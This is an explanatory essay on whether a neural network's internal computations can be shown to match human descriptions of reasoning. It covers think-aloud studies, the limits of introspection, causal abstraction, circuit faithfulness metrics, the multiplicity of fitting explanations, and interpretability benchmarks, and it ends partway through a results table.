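# Whether a neural network's internal concepts can be shown, or made, to match the way people describe thinking

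## How people report thinking, and what a neural network contains

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between input and output. A network computes its answers using a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts little by little to improve the outputs. No programmer writes the intermediate steps, so researchers have to discover them by inspection and experiment. Researchers also ask whether people can describe those steps in the terms they use for their own thinking.

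When people explain how they worked out the number of legs on an animal that spins webs, they will probably report thinking of "spider" and then "eight". *J-Space*, a tutorial from the AI model host Hugging Face, gives this as a typical case of two-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on an intermediate fact that the question leaves out. A language model may also answer "eight", but several different computations would produce that answer. The network might compute a representation of spiders and use it to get the number of legs. It might have learned a direct association between webs, legs and the word "eight", without representing spiders in between. It might output "eight" for any question about the legs of something small. Or two of these computations might run in parallel and both contribute to the answer.

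The right answer does not tell these apart. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, makes the point with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped its hoof fourteen times when someone asked for seven times two. Hans was picking up unintended cues from his handler and the crowd. When a child passes a psychological test, Grzankowski argues, we have good reason to credit the child with the adult's way of passing it, because we already know that children's brains resemble adults' brains. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, so somebody has to look inside. (He does not think that models are mere mimics. He thinks the evidence that they aren't will have to come from their internals.)

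### Programs built from what people said

The idea of drawing thought as a graph of nameable steps comes from early artificial intelligence. From the 1950s on, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, wrote programs meant to solve problems the way people do, and checked them against recordings of people thinking aloud. They often used the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit. The solver is told that D is 5 and must find the other digits that make the sum correct.

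*Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) reproduces the instructions. The solver had to talk the whole time, "saying whatever is on your mind at each moment, however fragmentary", and after any silence the experimenter said "please talk". One solver, Subject 3, first noted that both D's are 5 and that T is therefore zero. He looked for another T and found none. Then he turned to the column where two L's add up to R and reasoned that R had to be odd, because two equal numbers make an even number and he was carrying a 1.

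The researchers drew a "problem behavior graph" from a transcript like this. Each node is a state of knowledge, which is everything the solver knows at that moment, such as "T equals 0" and "R is odd". Each branch is an operator, a step that turns one state of knowledge into the next. Subject 3's graph needed only four operators: work through a column, assign a value to a letter, list the values a letter could have, and test whether a digit is allowed. Time runs from left to right and then down the page, and the graph starts a new line when the solver goes back to an earlier state. The opening of Subject 3's session becomes a short chain (column 1 yields T = 0 and a carried 1, column 2 yields an odd R) and then a step back, because he went through column 2 again.

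Much of this graph comes from the analyst. Waterman and Newell fixed the possible kinds of knowledge and the four operators before they drew any nodes. Their program for automating the work, PAS-I, also filled in steps that the solver never mentioned. It treated every piece of knowledge as the output of some operator and searched backwards for that operator. In their worked example, the solver knows that R is 7 but doesn't say how. PAS-I filled in that column 1 produced a carried 1, the solver tried L = 3, and column 2 then gave 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The program chose this history because it fitted the rest of the graph best. Waterman and Newell acknowledged that they had not yet investigated whether other graphs would fit the same transcript.

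As evidence that such a graph matches the solver's thinking, Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, pointed to the order in which people fill in the letters. There are 362,880 ways to give nine digits to nine letters, yet the successful solvers all went in roughly the same order, starting with T, then E and R, then A and L. A program that always works on the column with the fewest unknowns follows that order too. This is evidence against blind trial and error, but it is weaker evidence that the program and the person share a mechanism, because the arithmetic of the puzzle pushes any sensible solver towards that order. Simon and Newell themselves wrote that watching people solve problems reveals only a little about the system doing the solving and a great deal about the structure of the task. The same problem arises with a neural network that answers the spider question. If the facts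 allow only one sensible route to the answer, a description of that route will look right whether or not the network takes it.

Think-aloud studies later went out of fashion, largely because transcribing and coding the recordings took so much labour. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) revived the approach with language-processing software. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to combine numbers into 24, and used the software to turn the transcripts into search graphs. The software's coding agreed moderately well with human coding.

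Other researchers used graphs to represent knowledge rather than episodes of thinking. In a semantic network, each node is labeled with a concept and each link with a relation. A program can follow the links to answer questions that nobody had in mind when storing the facts. For example, it can infer "a canary has wings" from "a canary is a bird" and "a bird has wings". Answering the spider question would take two links, one from web-spinning to SPIDER and one from SPIDER to 8.

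The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed in 1975 that thinking runs on an inner language. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini says that such a language needs, at minimum, parts that act as subjects and predicates, and that these must combine into something like simple sentences, which combine into complex ones. Fodor's "classical" version adds that the sentences are strings of digital symbols and that the mind processes them much as an ordinary computer runs code. Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules this version out, because neurons do not process digital strings. He defends a weaker version, in which some brain states mirror some of the structure of language but encode it nondigitally. Defenders of Fodor often reply that neurons are an implementation detail. Piccinini answers that hardware limits which representations a system can process, and therefore which algorithms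 it can follow.

A trained neural network resembles the brain in this respect. Its internal states are lists of continuously varying numbers, and no programmer put word-like symbols into them. If the network contains anything like SPIDER, it must be a pattern in those numbers.

### Why people's reports can be wrong

All of this work assumed that people can say, at least roughly, how they think. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) challenged that assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

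Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who give reasons for a choice are applying a general theory about what causes such choices, rather than looking back at the process. Another of their studies supports this quite well. Students read a grim scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to how strongly the scene affected them. Most of those who had read it said that it had increased the effect, and those who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same thing. This similarity suggests that the first group's account probably didn't come from their experience of reading the passage.

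Nisbett and Wilson list several weak points in the stockings study. The shoppers may have suspected that position affected their choice and denied it to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who gave another reason could have been partly right. The researchers asked all their questions seconds or minutes after the choice. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people might report more accurately if someone told them in advance to pay attention to the process and interrupted them in the middle of it.

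Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, built their reply around that last possibility. They argued that people can reliably report information they are attending to at the time, which they hold in short-term memory. Reports go wrong when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer. Saying a thought aloud as it occurs needs no extra processing if the thought is already in words, while putting an image into words needs some. Reporting only one kind of thought, or explaining one's motives, requires filtering or inference, which introduces errors. The shoppers had to explain their motives after the fact, and they had no reason to notice the true cause.

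The two papers are closer than Hurlburt (1990) suggests in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, which treats this exchange as typical of the polarized positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon accept the errors and explain when to expect them. They are also strict about how to weigh a report. If a solver says, when asked, that he used subgoals, that is poor evidence, since a person could say so without remembering any. If he immediately names particular subgoals that are relevant to the problem and fit what he did, the report is much harder to explain without supposing that he remembers them.

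If the person who reports "spider", then "eight" had the idea of a spider in short-term memory, Ericsson and Simon would expect a think-aloud report to include it. But "spider" is also the obvious explanation, so anyone asked to justify the answer would give it, including someone who had learned "webs, eight legs" as a bare fact. Nisbett and Wilson hold that reports are accurate when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The spider report is therefore likely to be true, although a false one would sound the same.

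### Why labels can mislead

The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized the programs on different grounds in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Some semantic networks contained a node HAPPINESS with an IS-A link to a node STATE-OF-MIND, and their programmers took this to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind. In a test quoted in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, McDermott proposed replacing the suggestive names with arbitrary ones to see whether one still admires the program. With STATE-OF-MIND renamed to G1073, the network contains only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "which looks much more dubious". The computer does exactly the same thing before and after the change, so any understanding that seemed to disappear was in the reader's head. McDermott called the habit of using such suggestive names "wishful mnemonics", and the programming magazine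 Dr. Dobb's lists it as one of three mistakes that the paper concentrates on.

Simon and Newell had seen part of this danger. They warned that when a theory uses a word like "search", listeners may imagine a little man inside the head who does the searching. They guarded against this by requiring the theory to run as a program, since a program with magical instructions does not run. That rules out the little man, but it doesn't answer McDermott's objection. The happiness network runs, which shows that its nodes do something, but they may not do what their names suggest.

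The risk is greater in one way with trained networks, because researchers add the labels after training. A researcher who sees that some internal quantity is high on many texts about spiders might label it "spider". But the quantity might track webs, Halloween, or anything with many legs. McDermott's renaming replaces "spider" with G1073, which leaves as evidence only which inputs make the quantity large and what else changes when someone alters it.

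### What there is to look at inside a network

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. The small version of Google's Gemma model on which Hugging Face ran the spider question has 34 layers.

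Most current language models are transformers, a design in which every token position keeps one running vector from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

Part of each layer, called attention, also brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the end of a question can pick up what the question was about. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Whatever happens between "webs" and "eight" therefore happens in these additions, which makes the two-step story testable. If the network gets to "eight" by way of "spider", something that represents spiders should appear in the residual stream in earlier layers, and the leg count should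 depend on it in later ones.

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes its output. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and they differ from one text to another. A neuron is one unit in the network's hidden layers. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function, such as setting negative values to zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation.

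The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, one that is active for spiders and silent otherwise. Many researchers look instead for directions in the space of activations, and they call a direction that they take to stand for one concept a feature. Suppose that the residual stream had only two numbers at each position. Let the direction for "spider" be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "ant" be (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. Now suppose that the vector at some position is (3.8, 3.4). To find how much "spider" it contains, multiply the matching entries and add:

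3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5

The same calculation for "ant" gives 3.8 × 0.8 − 3.4 × 0.6 = 1. The vector contains five units of spider and one of ant, but neither 3.8 nor 3.4 means anything by itself, so examining the numbers one at a time would not reveal the spider.

Two numbers leave room for only two directions at right angles, so readings start to mix when a third concept is added, such as "web" with direction (1, 0). A vector made of five units of "spider" and nothing else is (3, 4), which gives a reading of 3 for "web". This mixing matters for real networks if they store more features than they have neurons by letting directions overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

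A reading of this kind shows that information about spiders is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers change an activation while the network is running and see what happens to the output. In the two-number example, a researcher could swap the amounts of spider and ant by replacing (3.8, 3.4) with (4.6, −2.2), which is one unit of spider and five of ant, and then let the remaining layers run. If the answer changes from "eight" to "six", the later layers were using that direction to get the leg count. If it stays at "eight", either the later layers weren't using the direction or some other route was enough to produce the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports from experiments of this kind that certain word-like patterns causally affect how its model performs on reasoning tasks.

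### Three questions about whether a description is faithful

Researchers call a description of a network faithful when it matches the computation that produced the output, rather than merely sounding plausible. The word covers three questions, and a description can do well on one and badly on another.

One test of a description is whether someone who had it, but not the network, could predict the network's answers, preferably for new inputs as well. "Find the animal, then count its legs" predicts "eight" for the animal that spins webs and "six" for the insect that makes honey. But a table of memorized answers would give the same results. Simon and Newell compared this to a magic trick, where we can be certain that a rabbit will come out of the hat and still have no idea how it got there. Testing on unusual questions helps, because a memorized table covers fewer of them than a general method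 does. It still can't establish which mechanism the network uses, because different mechanisms can give the same answers on every input that anyone tries.

Nisbett and Wilson could tell that their shoppers were wrong to cite the fabric as the cause of their choice only because they knew independently that the stockings were all the same. Interpretability researchers have a big advantage over psychologists because they can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like. But an intervention tests only the quantity that the researcher changed. If the "spider" direction actually stands for anything with eight legs, swapping it will still change the answer as the two-step story predicts, even though the story is wrong about what the first step is.

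A description can name a real cause of a model's output and still leave out others. Suppose that a model gives "eight" a probability of 90%, and that removing the spider direction lowers this to 50%. Then "spider" was a cause, but much of the remaining probability comes from something the description doesn't mention, perhaps a direct association between webs and eight. Nisbett and Wilson similarly admitted that position may have been only one of several causes. A description that names real but minor causes may also predict the output badly, because the output depends mostly on causes it omits.

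Any description that a person can read leaves something out. Subject 3's graph, for example, has no node for writing down a digit, and Waterman and Newell left such steps out on purpose. The only complete account of a network's run is the full list of its weights and activations, which contains billions of numbers and would be impossible for anyone to follow. But researchers can test whether the omitted parts matter to the output. One way is to disable everything in the network that the description does not mention and see whether the answer is still "eight".

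## What it would take for a graph to match a network's computation

Disabling the rest of a network doesn't show whether the parts that remain do what their labels suggest. The spider story is a small graph in which the question determines an animal and the animal determines a number of legs. To check it, researchers have to say which activations correspond to the "animal" node and what should happen when they change those activations. The theory of causal abstraction covers both. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published the definition that most of this work uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into an experimental method.

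### Swapping part of one run into another

The method starts with a hypothesis in the form of a causal graph, in which each node is a variable and an arrow means that one variable depends on another. An alignment then assigns a group of activations to each node. In the formal definition, restated in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), the groups cannot overlap, some activations may belong to no node, and a rule for each group translates its activations into a value for the node. Many different activations can translate into the same value, so a simple graph can describe a complicated network.

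Geiger and colleagues explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. A person would probably add the first two and then the third. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network does the same, and stores a + b in a certain group of activations. She runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 7). She then performs an interchange intervention, which means she runs the base input again but overwrites that group with its values from the source run.

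If the group holds a + b, it now carries 4 + 5 = 9, and the rest of the network adds the 3 from the base input:

9 + 3 = 12

If the network starts with b + c instead, and the group holds that sum, it now carries 5 + 7 = 12, and the rest of the network adds the 1:

1 + 12 = 13

If later layers do not use the group at all, the answer stays at 6.

The original illustration uses the source (4, 5, 6), which gives 12 for both orders of adding and so doesn't distinguish them. Even (4, 5, 7) leaves some doubt, because a network that starts with a + c would also output 13. The definition therefore requires the network and the graph to agree on every pair of inputs. Three digits make 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs. If the network and the graph agree on all of them, and also when the researcher swaps the group that carries c, the graph is an exact abstraction of the network.

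For the spider question, the source could be the question about the insect that makes honey. The graph predicts that swapping in the source's "animal" activations will change the answer to "six".

Trained networks rarely match a graph perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network and the graph give the same answer ÷ swaps tested

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a graph that scores 100% as an exact abstraction of the network, and one that scores lower as an approximate abstraction. A score also has to be compared with guessing, since 50% is no better than chance on a task with evenly balanced yes-or-no answers.

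Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a logic task in which a model reads two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or neither. The program that generated the correct labels works like a tree, comparing matching words, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. A version of BERT, an early transformer from Google, got 88% right on a hard test set, and an older type of network got 46%. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found that BERT partly followed the tree, but they found no such structure in the other network. This result is reassuring because the method separated a model that could do the task from one that couldn't.

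However, a concept may not have neurons of its own. In the two-number example above, overwriting either number would disturb both "spider" and "ant". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore changes coordinates before swapping. Written as amounts of spider and ant, the vector (3.8, 3.4) becomes (5, 1). If the source run has one unit of spider, the swap replaces the 5 with 1, giving (1, 1). Changing back gives (1.4, 0.2), which replaces the original vector in the network. Researchers don't know the right coordinates in advance, so the method, distributed alignment search, learns them by adjusting the change of coordinates until the swaps give the answers that the graph predicts. This means the method both looks for a match and measures it, and it can succeed for the wrong reasons.

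### Scoring a circuit by removing everything else

Interchange interventions test what a part of the network represents. In an older line of work, researchers try to find where the computation happens. They pick out a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections, and check that it is enough on its own to do the task.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, scored circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 32,491 connections between its components. They ran the model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to a plural verb. On every connection outside the circuit, they substituted the activations from a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to a singular one. If the circuit is enough, the model should still prefer the plural. The score is

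faithfulness = (m − b′) ÷ (b − b′)

where b is the whole model's performance on the clean prompt, b′ is its performance on the corrupted prompt, and m is its performance when only the circuit gets clean activations. Suppose that performance is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones, and that b is 0.8, b′ is −0.6 and m is 0.59. The circuit then scores 1.19 ÷ 1.4 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 using only 1–2% of the connections.

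They also found that comparing the parts of two circuits is a poor way to predict how well each performs the other's task. Their circuit for naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and their circuit for matching capitals to countries had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical nodes. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

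A circuit can score highly and still be incomplete, for example if it lacks components that normally make the right answer less likely. The score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-scored a well-known GPT-2 circuit and got different results depending on whether they disabled components or connections, and whether they substituted average activations or activations from other prompts. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

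Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example of how much the replacement value matters when testing neurons. He chose 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that seemed important for answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But when he gave them the values they take on *other* capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information specific to Paris. Someone who ran only the zeroing test might have mislabeled them "capital of France".

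### With flexible enough maps, any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search allows only linear changes of coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens without one. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

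- The possible inputs are countable. This is true of text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for untrained transformers if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations would produce it.
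- The network is big enough, and its layers come in a suitable order, to give each node of the algorithm a neuron of its own and leave a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only swaps that use values from actual inputs, which are also the only swaps that researchers usually perform.

The adding network illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the network starts with a + b. Each input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can recover a, b and c from them, calculate b + c and put the result in a separate coordinate. When a researcher swaps that coordinate, she usually gets a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. Nothing determines which activations this combination should translate back into, so the map can send it to activations that make the network answer 13. The swap then gives exactly the result that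 the b + c graph predicts, although it is the map that adds b and c and the network never does.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, because such a map needs perfect information about the network and its activations. The proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. So they tried learning maps from data, comparing maps that select individual neurons, linear maps and nonlinear maps. The nonlinear maps were small neural networks that can run in reverse.

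In one task, a network receives four short vectors and must decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With linear maps, the obvious graph, which checks the two equalities separately, fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With nonlinear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it also fitted untrained networks with random weights with over 80% accuracy.

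The other main task used Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training. The model reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and it should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Of the four model sizes tested, only the larger two learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to even *untrained* models of all four sizes. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex maps gave near-perfect accuracy at every earlier step too.

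Perhaps the most worrying result is in an appendix. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use algorithms they had chosen, and linear maps could identify the algorithm but the more powerful nonlinear maps could not. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r are yes-or-no facts about the input. This always has the same answer as "q and (p or r)". They trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first formula in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps matched the first formula perfectly and the second with only about 75% accuracy. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished. When they trained a network on the second formula, linear maps again picked out the correct one, while nonlinear maps matched both perfectly.

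### Counting the explanations that fit

Several explanations can pass even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) built networks small enough that they could search the possible explanations systematically. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

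They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they interpreted each circuit by assigning each of its neurons a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate formulas and looking for neurons that might represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula.

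As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

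These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. Those two gates give different outputs only for a combination of signals that never reaches that neuron, so few people would care which is right. Other differences are real. In half of the interpretations, one first-layer neuron is a NAND gate, which is on unless both inputs are 1, and in the other half it is a NOR gate, which is on only when both are 0. The neuron's activation is intermediate when just one input is 1, so its label depends on where the analyst draws the line between "off" and "on".

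The experiments also assume that every node is either 0 or 1, and a network with six hidden neurons is far smaller than a language model. Studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in larger networks, though they disagree about how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different components do the same job in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, it may not matter much which one a researcher finds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its alternative circuits are not interchangeable.

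Yavuz also ran an experiment similar to the spider question. He wrote two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris, and tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. For each question he chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France") to the final one. Twelve random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. A researcher who found one of these subsets would therefore be wrong to call it the only place where the model stores "France". Part of the effect was disruption, because activations from an unrelated question also reduced the model's preference for the right answer.

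### Ways to narrow the choice

Most researchers keep the maps linear. This assumes that a network encodes each concept as a direction, or as a flat space spanned by a few directions, so that a change of coordinates is enough to isolate it. The evidence for this assumption is decent. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, and linear maps identified the right formula in the networks with a known algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use clearly nonlinear codes.

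The lack of counterexamples to the linear hypothesis is weaker evidence than it seems, because the usual tools would tend to miss them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and the standard form of distributed alignment search all produce linear features. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. The researchers lean towards the linear hypothesis but admit that they can't justify it formally. Requiring linear maps would also not rule out the many explanations of the XOR network, because those explanations did not depend on nonlinear maps.

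Another option is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. This assumes that a network encodes a concept the same way across examples, so a map that really captures "the names are in this order" will also work for new names. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even complex maps failed on the untrained network. On the trained network, nonlinear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps worked reasonably well.

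Testing a map on new inputs is probably the most useful safeguard, but the kind of new input matters. In the task with four vectors, the researchers tested the maps on fresh random vectors, and nonlinear maps still reached over 80% on untrained networks. The two-formula experiment also used fresh vectors, and nonlinear maps still fitted the wrong formula. Generalization can show that a map depends on something the network learned without showing which algorithm the network runs.

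One could also prefer the simplest explanation that works. That makes sense if networks encode the concepts they use in simple ways, and there is some support for this, since increasingly simple maps were enough for a perfect match as Pythia's training went on. But someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a property off a network's activations, because a powerful probe can memorize the answers instead of finding them in the network. They proposed several ways of balancing complexity against accuracy but never settled on one. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR networks either, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

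We may not need to choose a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets her do so, whatever it implies about how the network encodes concepts, but this is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the model thought of a spider.

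Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the idea of a class of explanations precise by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them test whether two models work alike without knowing how either works. They make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its method for the task unchanged. Then they check whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, both results should be equally likely, and the score, called congruity, is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

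They tested this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted the numbers, with 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected broad similarities. On the task with the two names, where earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

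The method also assumes linearity, since it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that it would work less well for concepts that lie on complicated curved surfaces. Researchers must know each model's circuit well enough to avoid changing it. They must also limit which alignments they allow. Without such limits, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that every circuit implements every algorithm for the task.

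Sun and Toneva suggest using congruity to save work. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model matches the 160-million-parameter one on the task with the two names, so a researcher could study the small model and apply the result to the large one. She would still have to find a graph for the small model, and more than one graph would probably fit it.

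## Tests on networks whose workings are known and on networks with nothing to find

When several graphs fit the same network, researchers cannot look up which one is right, so it is also hard to judge the methods that produce the graphs. Researchers usually check a circuit that a method finds in GPT-2 against one that someone found by hand, which may also be wrong. They therefore also test their methods on networks whose answers they already know. Some of these networks run a program that a person wrote, and some are small enough to work out almost completely. Others have random weights, so a method that reports a learned concept in them has made a mistake.

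### Turning a program into a network

RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One type of instruction applies a function to each position separately, as part of each transformer layer does. For the input "hello", the positions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and tripling them gives 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. The other type, which corresponds to attention, selects positions and averages the values there.

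*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) described a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One of the programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given "xacx", it first marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. Then it averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr draws a graph of these instructions, works out which values each can produce, and picks a ready-made block of weights for each instruction. It then arranges the blocks in layers and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. The finished network keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. McDermott's objection to suggestive names does not apply here, because the number labelled "is_x" does record whether the letter is an x.

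Compiled networks, however, look very little like trained ones. Sun and Toneva point out that most of their weights are zero, they have no superposition, and they often have more layers than they need. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a step that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's (their average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The original had a separate slot for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed version seemed to store the place as a single number. The compressed network's workings were therefore only partly known.

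Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to run the compiled programs instead. They matched each part of a program to a component of the new network and trained the network to do three things:

- give the right answer;
- respond to a swap in a matched component just as the program would;
- keep the same answer after a swap in an unmatched component.

The third requirement was new. Without it, components that were supposed to be idle affected the output. The collection has 86 small models, including one that removes repeated words and one that flags spam by its keywords. In the 16 models used for the main tests, both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. In a comparison on one task, the weights were distributed much more like a normally trained network's than Tracr's were.

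Even these networks' workings are not perfectly known. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some supposedly idle components affected the output. In one model, zeroing the median unmatched component changed 75% of the answers. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that zeroing is an unreliable test because it can push a network into states it never normally reaches.

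### How well methods recover a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues compared several ways of finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that makes little difference to it. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refined version averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs.

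ACDC clearly beat the simple gradient method. A randomly chosen ACDC score has a probability of about 0.91 of being higher than a randomly chosen score from the simple method. ACDC was not significantly better than the refined version of the gradient method. The simple method's poor scores may be an artifact of the benchmark, whose models had unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they passed every swap test.

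For *MIB*, a larger benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one model with a known circuit for the task with two names, like Juana and Kristi. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random one outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing should score about 0.5. On ordinary models such as GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit, they measured how much the behaviour of the circuits each method found differed from the whole model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

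| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | Mismatch on GPT-2 small, same task (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Refined gradient method, stepping through activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Simple gradient method, substituting average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Simple gradient method, substituting activations from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Changing each connection in turn and measuring the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |

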